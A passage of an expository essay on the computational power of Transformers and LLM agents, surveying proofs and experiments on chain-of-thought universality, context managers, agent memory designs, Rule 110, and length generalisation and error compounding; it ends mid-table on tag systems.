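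Brösamle and Eckstein's own construction is closer to real models. It uses softmax attention and rounds numbers heavily, but the model gets deeper and wider as the window grows. Nearly every value inside the network is −1, 0 or 1, and extra layers correct rounding errors by moving values back to the nearest of these. Positions are in binary, and the model uses binary search to find the last token that wrote to a cell, determining the token's position one binary digit at a time. Increasing the window from a thousand tokens to a million therefore only about doubles the depth. They estimate that bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, would be precise enough for windows of around 10³⁸ tokens.

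In a second version, the model periodically writes a summary of the tape, the state and the head position, then continues from the summary alone. The number of steps between summaries is proportional to the summary's length, so the summaries increase the total number of tokens by only a constant factor. The window grows with the memory the machine uses instead of with its running time.

| Proof | Window grows with | Precision grows with | Model size grows with | Tokens per machine step |
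|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | time | log of time | fixed | one |
| Merrill and Sabharwal | time | log of time | fixed | one |
| Li and Wang, one queue | memory | fixed | fixed | up to the memory used |
| Li and Wang, several queues | memory | fixed | fixed | a small power of the memory |
| Jiang and colleagues | exponential of time | time | fixed | exponentially many in total |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | time | log log of time | log of time | a constant number |
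| Brösamle and Eckstein, with summaries | memory | log log of memory | log of memory | a constant number |

Brösamle and Eckstein also tested which kind of growth helps when models have to learn. They trained small Transformers to imitate a program that solves Sudokus by trial and error. A six-layer model learned to do this with summaries, but without them it did badly on the longest solutions, even though it had trained on solutions of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, while switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This result fits their theory better than it fits the proofs in which precision grows, though it comes from a single task with small models.

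A larger, 12-layer model was trained only on puzzles with solutions of up to 4,096 tokens. The summaries let it solve 92 of the 100 hardest test puzzles, each of which took between one and nine million tokens. Harder Sudokus need more steps but no more memory, so the stretches between summaries stayed as short as they had been in training.

### More steps without more text

A looped Transformer runs the same block of layers several times before it produces a token. If a block has four layers and runs 16 times, each token gets 64 layers of sequential computation from four layers of weights.

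A fixed number of loops still gives constant depth, so a single pass stays inside TC0. If the number of loops grows with the input, the model has enough rounds to combine the five-ball swaps in pairs. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in 2025 that a logarithmic number of loops lets a model imitate any finite automaton, or solve the one-way network problem, without writing any intermediate steps.

Loops can also replace part of a chain of thought. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) adapts the several-queue construction so that the model carries out one queue step per loop and writes a token only after the last loop. With ten loops per token, a run that would have taken a million tokens takes 100,000, and the window is a tenth as long. The simulated machine's memory stays the same size, but most of it moves into the internal results that the model stores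 for every loop at every position.

The saving is limited because the theorem allows only about as many loops as the queue method needs tokens per machine step. At best, the model still writes a constant number of tokens per step. Merrill and Sabharwal's model needs only one, but it requires growing precision and a much longer window. Zhou and Lu also assume the input is already in the model's stored results when the run begins, and they don't show that a model could put it there by reading a prompt.

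In such a model, the length of the written text would no longer show how much sequential work the model had done. With ten loops per token, a reader would see only every tenth step. Zhou and Lu suspect the method would also be hard to learn, because ordinary training on text gives the model no direct feedback about the nine steps in between, but they have not tested this.

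## Is a deployed system with a fixed context window Turing-complete?

A deployed system with a fixed context window can be Turing-complete, but only if the software around the model provides memory outside the window. The model alone cannot be, because a fixed window can hold only a finite number of different texts, and a table could list the next token for each of them. The system's computational power therefore depends on its context manager, the code that decides which stored text the model reads at each step.

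### One system or a series of systems

Cui and colleagues describe a deployed system as a model with constant weights, context window and precision, together with a rule for picking the next token and a context manager. They call this combination a fixed system. To match a given Turing machine, a single fixed system has to handle inputs of every length.

Most proofs that chain of thought makes Transformers universal apply to a scaling family of models whose window or precision grows, rather than to a single fixed model. Cui and colleagues reviewed 14 earlier works and found that the window grows in all of them and the precision stays fixed in only two. They compare these results to John Savage's 1972 theorem about circuits. If a Turing machine solves a problem in T steps, then for each input length a circuit of about T² gates can solve it too, but this doesn't make any single circuit Turing-complete.

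I think proofs that need ever more precise arithmetic clearly describe a series of models, while Li and Wang's queue construction is a borderline case. Its weights stay the same as its window grows, so the window looks a lot like a Turing machine's tape, and a Turing machine that uses more tape for a longer input is still the same machine. But extra tape leaves a Turing machine's rules unchanged, while Li and Wang's model needs a new formula for the distances between tokens whenever its window grows.

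### What different context managers add

The simplest context manager drops the oldest text when the window is full. The next token then depends only on what is in the window, so the system is a finite automaton with one state for each possible window. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the number of states has about five million digits.

Other context managers have the model summarise old text and keep only the summary. The coding tools Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) all have a command for this. Cui and colleagues prove that a system that summarises this way is still no more powerful than a finite automaton. They simulate the system with a machine that reads the input once, from left to right, and copies it into a work area the size of the window. When the work area is full, the machine computes the summary, erases everything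 else and reads on. It never needs more than a fixed amount of memory.

A system with a fixed context window cannot check, at every length, whether the second half of a text repeats the first, for the same reason that a finite automaton cannot match brackets. It also cannot always check whether a sum of two binary numbers is correct. Brösamle and Eckstein's summaries allow universal computation only because the context window grows with the memory the computation needs.

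The proof covers systems whose only memory is the context window. The coding tools can also edit files and run commands, so the proof doesn't limit what they can do as a whole.

A queue makes the system much more powerful. It works like the one in Li and Wang's construction, except that the context manager keeps it outside the model, which reads only the tokens at the front. Suppose the window is two tokens long and the stored text is A B C D. The model reads A B and writes X, the stored text becomes B C D X, and the model next reads B C. Ordinary chat software gives the model the newest text rather than the oldest.

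Each step removes one token and adds one, so the stored text never gets longer than the input. A linear-space machine can therefore do everything this system can. The reverse is also true. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini showed in 2024 that the queue can simulate a tape even with a two-token window. Cui and colleagues completed the argument by proving that a one-layer Transformer can implement any table that gives one output token for each pair of input tokens. Its two attention heads mix the pair in different proportions, and the network after them identifies the two tokens from these mixtures.

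A full Turing machine requires stored text that can grow. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini proved that letting the model add up to two tokens for each one the manager deletes is enough. A normal model produces only one token per pass, but Cui and colleagues sketch a workaround in which the manager calls the model twice on the same pair, with a different marker each time, and deletes a token only after the second call.

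Schuurmans argued in 2023 that a fixed model also becomes universal if it can read from and write to a separate memory. He tested a real language model on every single-step operation of a universal programming language, though he didn't prove how a Transformer would carry them out.

| What the context manager does | Power of the fixed system |
|---|---|
| Drops old text, or replaces it with a summary | at most a finite automaton |
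| Keeps a queue, adding one token per step and deleting one | a linear-space machine |
| Keeps a queue, adding up to two tokens per step and deleting one | a Turing machine |
| Lets the model read and write a separate memory | a Turing machine |

Cui and colleagues conclude that context management affects a system's computational power more than the Transformer does. This seems right for computability classes, since one layer and a two-token window are enough for a linear-space machine. The proofs don't cover speed or accuracy, which depend heavily on the model.

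### A Llama model that follows 1,857 rules

Lewandowski and colleagues used a queue to prove that specific existing models can take part in universal computation. They started from a Lag system, a rule-following device that the logician Hao Wang described in 1963. At each step, it reads the first few symbols of a string, finds the matching rule, adds that rule's output to the end of the string, and deletes the first symbol.

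They translated their 15-state universal Turing machine into a Lag system with 249 symbols and 1,857 rules. Every rule reads two symbols. Fourteen of the rules add two symbols to the string, which allows it to grow, and the rest add one.

A language model can take the place of the rule table:

1. The surrounding code sends the model a fixed prompt, followed by the two symbols at the front of the string.
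2. The model writes one or two symbols and then a stop marker.
3. The code discards the marker, adds the new symbols to the end of the string, and moves forward by one symbol.

The prompt never changes and the model reads only two symbols at a time, so it can receive only 1,857 different requests. If it always answers each one correctly, it will carry out a computation of any length without a mistake. The proof therefore consists of checking those 1,857 answers, and it relies on the hardware producing the same output for the same request every time.

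The team ran this check on Llama-4-17B-128E-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They found a working prompt by automated trial and error, using the rules the model got wrong as feedback. The final prompt contains the whole rule table, with each symbol written as a pair of tokens. The model got all 1,857 rules right with random sampling turned off. The team had earlier obtained the same result with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, but switched to an open model after Gemini 1.5 Pro became unavailable for checking.

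This is an extremely slow computer. Going once through a string of a million symbols takes a million requests, each with the full rule table in the prompt.

Lewandowski and colleagues then repeated the check on small networks with random, untrained weights. In place of a prompt, they trained an encoder, which turns each symbol into a list of numbers for the network to read, and a decoder, which turns the network's output back into a symbol. They tested attention networks, recurrent networks, and a third type that updates some of its own weights as it reads. They tried 30 random initialisations, and when the lists had 64 numbers, every run of every type got all 1,857 rules right.

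### How much of the power is in the model?

In both experiments, the unlimited memory is the string outside the model. The model keeps nothing from one request to the next. It only applies a finite table of 1,857 rules, which a few lines of ordinary code could also do. In the Llama experiment, the prompt contains the table, so the model only has to find the right row. Doing that without a single error tests the model's reliability, but it takes very little computation.

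The untrained networks' contribution is less obvious. A random network contains no information about the rules, so that information must come from the encoder and decoder, which were trained on every rule. The codes for 249 symbols, at 64 numbers each, contain nearly 16,000 adjustable values. But the encoder handles one symbol at a time, so only the random network combines the two symbols of a pair. Networks below a certain size failed at this, and larger ones succeeded whatever their random weights were.

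Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that universality comes from the decoding process and that training only makes this universality easier to use. Their experiments support this if "decoding" includes the unlimited string and, for the random networks, a trained encoder and decoder. They correctly say they use no external memory beyond the string, but without the string the system would be a finite automaton.

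### Theorems against a single Transformer

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, studied a model that has no context manager and reads its whole input and chain of thought directly, however long they are. They asked whether one such model, with constant weights, can reach the same final answer as a given Turing machine on every input for which the machine stops. They proved that it can't under several different sets of conditions.

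**Fixed precision.** This theorem covers tasks in which each further repetition of part of the input gives a new answer. In sums such as 1+1+1+1, for example, every extra "+1" gives a new total. Qiao and colleagues show that after enough repetitions, adding a certain number more doesn't change anything the model writes, so it gives the same answer to two sums with different totals.

The proof relies on rounding. The model represents the distance between tokens with sines and cosines, and once these are rounded they repeat exactly after a certain distance. Attention therefore treats the extra tokens the same as earlier ones. Either they get no attention, or there are so many that the total that attention divides by overflows and every token's share becomes zero. This happens only with very long inputs. If the model keeps four decimal places, the proof needs more than 100 million repetitions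 for each layer.

This theorem allows unlimited precision but requires the highest-scoring next token to lead by some fixed margin at every step. It covers tasks where changing a few tokens can change the answer even when the input is very long. In arithmetic, for example, changing a single plus sign to a multiplication sign can change the result from 1 to 0.

Attention averages over tokens, so a single token has less influence on the result as the text gets longer. For a model with L layers and a text of n tokens, Qiao and colleagues prove that changing one token, other than the last, changes the scores by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n. As n grows, this bound falls below any fixed margin. Chain of thought doesn't avoid the problem. If two inputs differ in one token and have different answers, the model's outputs must differ somewhere, and just before the first difference, the two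 texts it is processing are identical except for that one token.

For deep models, however, the formula becomes small only for extremely long texts. With 64 layers, (ln n)^63/n falls below 1 only for texts of more than 10^160 tokens. Qiao and colleagues also show that some Transformers are as sensitive as the formula allows, up to a constant factor, so no proof could tighten it by more than a constant factor for every model.

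Qiao and colleagues prove that, with unlimited precision and no minimum margin, training has zero probability of producing a model that works at every length if three conditions hold. First, small changes to the input must again be able to change the answer. Second, the training process must spread its possible results smoothly over a continuous range of weights. Third, each input must not have too many acceptable chains of thought, which for arithmetic means that their number must grow more slowly than roughly the square root of the input's length.

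The proof fixes every weight except the constants the model adds to its token scores. The model can respond differently to two nearly identical inputs only if the difference between two of these constants falls within a narrow interval. The interval's width shrinks towards zero as the inputs get longer, so randomly distributed constants have no chance of meeting this requirement at every length.

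Suitable weights may exist even if training has zero probability of landing on them exactly. Qiao and colleagues point out that their two theorems about unlimited precision don't carry over to real models, whose weights are rounded. Rounding leaves only finitely many possible models, so if one of them works, the chance of finding it need not be zero. They leave open whether an unlimited-precision Transformer can be Turing-complete when none of the extra conditions apply.

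### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

These results look incompatible with the proofs that Transformers are universal, but the proofs describe different systems.

| Proof of universality | Why the negative theorems do not rule it out |
|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal | Precision grows, and hard attention can give one token all the weight however long the text is |
| Jiang and colleagues | Precision grows, the proof chooses the weights, and the winning token needs no fixed lead |
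| Li and Wang | Precision is fixed, but the window and the formula for distances change as the computation needs more memory |
| Lewandowski and colleagues | The model reads only a fixed prompt and two symbols at a time |

The last row is the most relevant to deployed systems. The fixed-precision theorem depends on one model reading an extremely long text all at once. If ordinary code stores the text and passes the model a small piece at a time, the model never receives an input long enough for the theorem to apply.

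### Agents with memory

Qiao and colleagues use the same idea to prove that agents can be Turing-complete with fixed-precision models. Their agent has a decision model, an execution model, a memory of unlimited size, and simple tools that search and edit the memory. To simulate a Turing machine, the memory stores the tape, with a marker that shows the machine's state and the position of its head. Each round of the simulation has four steps:

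1. The decision model checks whether the machine has stopped.
2. If it hasn't, a search tool copies the marker and the cells on either side of it.
3. The execution model applies the machine's rule and writes a new version of this piece of tape.
4. An editing tool puts the new version back into the memory.

The size and precision of the models depend on how many states and symbols the Turing machine has, but not on the length of the input. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, and a single model with an extra prompt symbol can do both jobs. This is not quite a fixed system in Cui and colleagues' sense, because the decision model reads the entire memory and so needs a window that grows. That seems easy to fix, since the model only looks for a marker there, and a search tool could do the same.

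Qiao and colleagues tested the idea on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators, using Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and GLM-4.5-Air. In one condition, a model had to solve the whole expression in a single response of up to 1,024 tokens, including any reasoning. In the other, it worked as an agent. One call chose the next operation, another calculated it, and ordinary code wrote the result into the expression. For 15/5 + 19/3, the agent first replaced 15/5 with 3, then worked out 19/3 as a fraction, and then added the two to get 28/3.

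With 30 operators, the agents were more accurate by 23 percentage points for Llama, 18 for Qwen and 35 for GLM. On short expressions they sometimes did no better than the single response, or did worse, because every extra call is another chance to make a mistake and a wrong result stays in the memory. The results for GLM over all 1,300 expressions show both effects:

| Outcome for GLM-4.5-Air | Single response | Agent |
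|---|---|---|
| Correct | 948 | 1,084 |
| Mathematical error | 341 | 126 |
| Cut off or badly formatted | 11 | 90 |

The comparison was unequal. The agent could use up to 512 tokens per call, and a 30-operator expression takes about 60 calls, so it could write around 30 times as much as the single model. The token limit probably explains few of GLM's failures, since at most 11 of its single responses were cut off. But the agent still did far more computation, and the code kept a perfect copy of the expression for it. The experiment is decent evidence that models make fewer mistakes on long calculations when they take small steps and reliable software does the bookkeeping. It doesn't test the theorems, because 30-operator expressions are far shorter than the lengths at which the theorems apply.

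### From finite automata to Turing machines: designs for agents

Many agents have memory outside the context window but can use it only in restricted ways. Viriyasuthee classifies common designs by these restrictions, assuming that the model can read only a fixed amount at a time.

| Design | Example | Equivalent machine |
|---|---|---|
| A language model with a finite context and nothing else | plain text generation | finite automaton |
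| Splits a task into sub-tasks and finishes each one before returning to the task above it | ReAct, which alternates reasoning with tool use | deterministic pushdown automaton |
| Creates several sub-tasks and chooses which to pursue | Tree of Thoughts, which explores alternative lines of reasoning | pushdown automaton |
| Can also look up its own earlier results, using an unlimited supply of labels | Viriyasuthee's proposed design | Turing machine |
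| Can return to any stored result and rewrite it | Viriyasuthee's general model | Turing machine |

Sub-tasks correspond to a stack because the agent always returns to the most recent unfinished one. When a sub-task ends, the agent keeps only a short result from a finite list and loses access to the rest of the work. An agent that can rewrite any stored result avoids this restriction because it can arrange its notes in a line and use each one as a cell of tape, moving back and forth between neighbours.

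Adding document search does not necessarily help. An agent that bases each query only on its finite context can make only finitely many distinct queries, and Viriyasuthee argues that this gives it no more power than a stack. The agent can do better only if each label builds on earlier ones, so that it never runs out of new labels.

The difference also affects speed. Each Fibonacci number is the sum of the two before it. To compute the 30th, an agent that can look up earlier results needs about 30 steps, while one that cannot has to recompute the same numbers repeatedly and needs about 2.7 million calls. For a general task with N steps that depend on one another, Viriyasuthee estimates that the amount of computation grows as 2^N for the stack-based designs and as N² log N for the one with labels.

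These classes describe idealised designs rather than products. A ReAct agent counts as a pushdown automaton only if its tools give it no lasting memory. If a tool lets the agent save a file and later read or change any part of that file, the agent can do more than a pushdown automaton.

### Running code

An agent that can run programs doesn't need any of these constructions to be Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues remark that if the context manager can execute Python, the system is Turing-complete whatever the model is. A Python program can simulate any Turing machine, even if the model contributes nothing. To avoid this trivial result, their proofs allow the context manager only simple operations, such as moving tokens in and out of a queue.

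The systems that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell can call external tools, and many developers give them a Python interpreter. With an interpreter, a system is universal in the same sense as a laptop, meaning it can run any program until it runs out of memory. The model still has to write the right program, because the interpreter will run a wrong one too.

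## Does Turing-completeness say anything about intelligence?

Whether a system is Turing-complete tells us very little about how intelligent it is. Strictly speaking, no physical system, including the human brain, is Turing-complete. If we allow memory to grow as needed, a laptop is Turing-complete, and so are some devices simple enough to describe in two sentences.

### Brains and laptops are finite automata too

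In one sense, all present AI is weaker than a Turing machine, because every real computer has finite memory and is therefore a finite automaton. A context window of a million tokens, with a vocabulary of 100,000, has (10⁵)^1,000,000, or 10^5,000,000, possible contents. A laptop's memory has far more possible states, but still a finite number.

On standard physical assumptions, brains have finite memory too. The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found in 1981 that a region of limited size and energy can hold only a limited amount of information. His formula gives about 10⁴² bits for an object with the size and mass of a brain. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits for any observable process. So if finite memory ruled out general intelligence, it would rule out human intelligence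 too.

The Turing machine is still the more useful model of a computer. In theory, one can solve the halting problem for a laptop by running it until it stops or repeats an earlier state. But a machine that had passed through 10¹⁵ states every second since the beginning of the universe would have visited fewer than 10³³ of them, so waiting for a repeat is hopeless in general. The finite-automaton description is also unwieldy, because it needs a separate entry for every possible content of the memory. Adding memory therefore requires a new table, whereas the six Turing-machine rules for adding one to a binary number stay the same however long the number is.

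### A person with paper

Turing addressed finite memory when he analysed how people calculate. Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint the passage in *Turing and Post on Computability*, where "computer" means a person doing sums. The person works on paper divided into squares and can take in only a few symbols at a glance. Nobody can tell 9999999999999999 from 999999999999999 without counting the digits. The person also has a finite number of states of mind, because if there were infinitely many, some would be too alike to tell apart. Turing thought this limit mattered little, since the person can write more symbols on the paper instead of using a more complicated state of mind.

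Turing also gave a version of the argument that avoids states of mind. The person does one step, writes a note explaining how to continue, then goes away and forgets everything. When they come back, the note and the symbols on the paper are all they need to do the next step and write the next note. An AI agent that starts each session with an empty context window and a file of notes works similarly.

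The logician Emil Post independently published a very similar analysis in the same year. In it, a worker moves along a row of boxes, making and erasing marks. Because nobody could supply an infinite row, Post suggested starting with a finite one and adding directions for extending it. The memory never has to be infinite, as long as it can grow. In this looser sense, a person with a supply of paper is universal, and so is a language model that can read and edit files. A brain without paper and a model with only its context window are both finite automata.

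### Universality is cheap

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at the same time. Each cell contains a 0 or a 1. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, describes the whole system with two changes. A 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right contains a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if the cells on both sides contain 1s. Starting from a single 1, the first six rows are:

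```
00000001
00000011
00000111
00001101
00011111
00110001
```

Cook proved that this system can simulate any Turing machine. The starting row encodes the machine and its tape in a central pattern, with one fixed pattern repeating forever to the left and another to the right. Small moving patterns called gliders travel along the row, and their collisions carry out the computation.

Universal Turing machines can be almost as simple. Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small one could be, and in 1962 Marvin Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols. *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) describes a smaller one with two states and four symbols, although it needs repeating patterns on its tape, as Rule 110 does. It has at most eight rules, two more than the machine that adds one to a binary number.

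For decades these tiny machines seemed exponentially slow, which would have made their universality of little practical use. Neary and Woods proved that the machines need only polynomial time. In *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), they report that Rule 110 can simulate t steps of a Turing machine in about t² log t updates. A million-step computation would take around 20 trillion updates, ignoring constant factors.

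Nobody would call Rule 110 intelligent. It could run an intelligent program, if somebody wrote one and encoded it in the starting row, but the intelligence would come from the program.

Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) warn in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* that a sufficiently powerful encoder could do the computation itself, and people would wrongly credit the system that received the encoded input. The same concern applies to the untrained networks that needed trained encoders. For Rule 110, Cotler and colleagues showed that encoding and decoding take only polynomial time and modest memory, so its universality is genuine.

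In the 1940s, John von Neumann designed a cellular automaton containing a pattern that could carry out any computation and also build copies of itself. Cotler and colleagues also constructed a universal cellular automaton, but no pattern in it can replicate itself in any non-trivial way, even though this ability seems to go naturally with universality. Its computing heads leave arrows on the cells they pass, and a head stops when it meets another head or enters another head's territory. Each head can compute anything a Turing machine can, but it cannot pass information to another head, which replication would require. A proof of universality establishes what a system can compute from a suitably encoded input, but not what the system can do to its surroundings.

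### Is general intelligence a threshold?

General intelligence might be all or nothing, as Turing-completeness is. Thane Ruthenis argued for this in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, a 2023 forum post about making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He thinks that safety methods developed on systems without general intelligence will fail on systems with it.

His argument starts from the fact that a Turing-complete system can simulate every other computing system, while one that falls just short cannot. He argues that people are general in a similar way, because they can model any mathematical object by grouping details into abstractions, as when a chess player thinks of a series of moves as a strategy. Some objects are too complicated to hold in mind, but he considers this a quantitative limit that pen and paper can ease. He also thinks any capable agent would need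 this ability, because the world is larger than the agent's mind and the agent can't know in advance which abstractions it will need.

In the discussion below the post, Ruthenis clarified that by general intelligence he means a planning algorithm that can immediately use any new concept the mind constructs, not Turing-completeness itself. If you forgot everything about noughts and crosses, then read the rules and had an hour to think, you would probably notice that the centre square is valuable before playing a game in your head. Ruthenis believes that animals can't do this and that they learn what a thing is good for only by interacting with it. He says the planning algorithm is all or nothing because it depends on Turing-completeness, which is all or nothing.

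One commenter agreed that there is a threshold but thought it was extremely low, since even Rule 110 is above it. On this view, computers crossed it decades ago, as many animals probably did, and the improvements that matter come afterwards, from more memory, better algorithms and accumulated knowledge. Language and culture let people pool what they learned, which could explain the gap between humans and other animals without a special algorithm. The commenter also mentioned AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans using every computable model of its environment. AIXI is about as general as an agent can be, but practical approximations of it have not produced correspondingly better results.

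Ruthenis replied that if the threshold were that low, twentieth-century researchers who wrote AI programs by hand should have found general intelligence. The commenter answered that a machine's universality doesn't make it easy to find good programs for it. Rule 110 is an example of this. Anyone can run it on a home computer, but that doesn't help them find a starting row that would make it do physics.

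Ruthenis's claim that general intelligence inherits a sharp threshold from Turing-completeness doesn't follow. An ability can vary by degrees even if it has an all-or-nothing requirement. You can't play the piano without a piano, but pianists range from beginners to virtuosos. Ruthenis accepts that general minds can differ in working memory, in skill and in how often they reason generally. His planning algorithm might still have its own threshold, but evidence for that would have to come from studies of how minds and AI systems learn. He admits that such evidence is hard to get. A model that can play a newly invented game, for example, may succeed only because the game is similar to ones in its training data.

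### The giant lookup table

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person or a program and tries to work out which it is. Aaronson supposes that the judge will always decide before the conversation reaches 10²⁰ bits. A table could then list every possible conversation up to that length, together with what a particular person would say next. The table is finite, so a finite automaton could use it to pass the test. Aaronson concludes that if something prevents computers from passing, it has nothing to do with computability.

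The table would be too large to store even if it only covered messages the length of one long sentence. With only lower-case letters and spaces, there are more than 10¹²³ possible messages of 86 characters, which exceeds the 10¹²² bits in the cosmological limit. Leaving out the gibberish would allow longer messages, but the table would still eventually become too large, because the number of sensible conversations also grows exponentially with their length.

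A human brain can converse for hours with about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses. A language model with 32 billion 16-bit weights takes up 64 gigabytes, yet it can produce a next token for any text that fits in its context window. Neither has room to store a separate answer for every conversation, so both must work out their answers using patterns that many conversations share. This is much more interesting than their computability class, which they share with a lookup table.

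Some philosophers have used this difference in size to answer John Searle, whose Chinese Room thought experiment is meant to show that a program could pass the Turing test without understanding anything. They reply that his argument is persuasive only if we imagine something like the lookup table, and that a small, fast program would need abstract concepts and an ability to learn and reason, much as a mind does, in order to pass. Aaronson finds this reply extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it, because it implies that two systems with identical behaviour could differ in whether they are conscious just because one is exponentially larger.

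Aaronson himself concludes only that anyone who thinks no program could pass the Turing test must argue that it would take too much time or memory, or too long a program. They could conjecture that the resources have to grow exponentially with the length of the conversation, as they do for the lookup table. Aaronson sees no compelling evidence for this and little prospect of a proof. Mathematicians haven't even proved P ≠ NP, the widely believed conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

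Time matters as much as size. Most people can see at once that you can't put 1,001 pigeons into 1,000 holes with no more than one pigeon in each, because there are more pigeons than holes. Aaronson points out that the standard solvers of 2011, given the same problem as a logical formula, would try one arrangement after another for an exponential number of steps. Theorists have proved that large classes of algorithms can't avoid this. With enough time, a solver would reach the right answer too, so its method and the person's are equally good by the standards of computability theory. The person seems more intelligent because they noticed something that made the search unnecessary.

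### A table is not a method

A defender of computability could reply that the lookup table works only because the conversation has a maximum length. A child who has memorised the times tables up to 12 hasn't learned to multiply, while a child who knows long multiplication has a method that works for numbers of any size. If we treat every physical system as a finite automaton, we lose this distinction.

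A machine's class can also determine whether a task has a short program. A finite automaton that reads a 100-digit number and then repeats it needs at least 10¹⁰⁰ states, one for each number it might have to remember. A Turing machine can do this for numbers of any length with a few dozen rules. A universal Turing machine can also read a description of a new method and follow it, which is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence.

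This is a good reason to want a generally intelligent system to have memory that can grow, and to be universal when it does. But a cheap laptop meets this requirement, as does an agent that can edit files, so the requirement can't explain why some systems are much more intelligent than others. Some tasks also have no natural version of unlimited length. Aaronson doubts that an endless Turing test makes sense, because people can hold only finite conversations.

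The distinction between a table and a method is more useful when applied to what a model has learned. The small Transformers that tracked rearrangements had learned something much more compact than a table, but it did not work far beyond the lengths they were trained on.

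## Do trained models carry out long computations correctly?

In tests from 2025, models completed very long computations without a mistake when ordinary code gave them one step at a time and compared several answers to each step. Models working alone usually made a mistake eventually. Theorems about Turing-completeness don't imply either result, because they only establish whether some setting of the weights computes a function. Training may not find that setting, and a model that has learned the right method may still make mistakes applying it.

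With chain of thought, a Transformer can imitate any Turing machine, so some set of weights would let it add numbers of any length. But Nogueira and colleagues found in 2021 that models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on 15-digit sums, could not add 20-digit numbers, so training had not found a general method. Even with such a method, the models could still have miscopied a digit.

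### How long do the training examples need to be?

Length generalisation is a model's ability to handle inputs longer than any it trained on. Nogueira and colleagues observed it in models that trained on 30-digit numbers and then added 60-digit ones. Beyond a certain point, extra training examples made little difference, so a formula for how long the examples must be would be useful.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) that in general no such formula exists. They worked with C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check that brackets match and never nest more than four deep by testing whether the number of opening brackets so far, minus the number of closing ones, always stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. C-RASP programs recognise exactly the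 same sets of strings as a type of Transformer whose precision is fixed except inside attention, where it grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

Huang and colleagues proved in 2025 that an idealised learner will eventually generalise to all lengths on the tasks C-RASP can express, but they didn't say how long the training strings must be. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025) gave the first numerical bounds, for Transformers with one or two layers. Chen and colleagues found computable bounds for one-layer C-RASP programs and for some two-layer ones. For example, learning a one-layer program that tells whether a string has more a's than b's requires only strings up to a length that grows with the square of the largest constant the program may contain.

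Yang and colleagues showed that this breaks down for two-layer programs in general. The argument goes like this:

1. Suppose a formula gave a sufficient training length N for all programs up to a certain size. Any two such programs that behave differently would then have to differ on some string of length N or less, since otherwise the training data couldn't tell them apart.
2. One could therefore find out whether two programs always agree by running both on every string up to length N. In particular, one could find out whether a program rejects every string.
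3. For any system of equations such as x + y = z and x · y = z, there is a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the numbers of x's, y's and z's in it solve the equations. It rejects every string exactly when the equations have no solution in whole numbers.
4. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no program can decide, for every such system, whether it has a solution. So no program can compute N.

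The sufficient length therefore grows faster than any function a program can compute, but this growth reflects the worst program of each size. Many tasks, such as comparing the numbers of a's and b's, need only short training strings. Yang and colleagues show that no single rule can determine, for every task, when the training strings are long enough.

Real hardware has fixed precision everywhere, and under that condition a computable bound on the necessary string length does exist. Yang and colleagues prove that strings of length exponential in the program's size are enough, and that in the worst case at least one string that long is necessary. If the bound were 2 to the power of the program's size, a program of 100 symbols would need strings of up to about 10³⁰ symbols, so the guarantee is of little practical use. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026)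 similarly shows, by a different method, that two fixed-precision Transformers that agree on every string up to a certain length must agree on all longer ones. It gives two formulas for that length, and which one is smaller depends on the case.

All these results assume a learner that sees every string up to the chosen length and fits them perfectly, and real training does neither. The negative result probably still holds in practice, since the problem should be harder for a real model than for an ideal learner, but the positive results don't guarantee that a real model will generalise.

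### Small error rates over many steps

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps correctly with probability pᵗ. With 99% accuracy per step, it completes 100 steps correctly about 37% of the time. LeCun used this kind of calculation in a 2023 talk to argue that models which generate text one token at a time are doomed.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the formula round to find how many steps a model can take before its chance of success drops to s. The answer is ln(s)/ln(p). With s at 50%, it gives the last column here:

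| Accuracy per step | Chance of 100 correct steps | Steps at a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Raising a model's accuracy on each step from 99% to 99.9% lets it manage tasks ten times as long, but looks like a tiny improvement on a benchmark of short questions. Sinha and colleagues think this is why short benchmarks can give the impression that progress is slowing down.

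The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant and that the model never corrects itself, but neither has to be true. Suppose a checker catches nine out of ten mistakes, never rejects a correct step, and has the model redo the steps it rejects. The error rate then falls from 1% to about 0.1%, and the chance of 100 correct steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Compounding errors make long tasks hard for a system that never corrects its mistakes, but not necessarily for every language model.

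### Following a machine's rules

Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Reasoning of Large Language Models*, tested directly whether models can act as simple computers. They used tag systems, which work on a queue of symbols. At each step, the first symbol determines what to add at the end of the queue, and then the first two symbols disappear. In one of their examples, the queue starts as B A E E C, and the rules are:

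| First symbol | Add to the end |
|---|---|
| A | E D A B C |
| B | D |
| C | E E E D D |
| D | B C |
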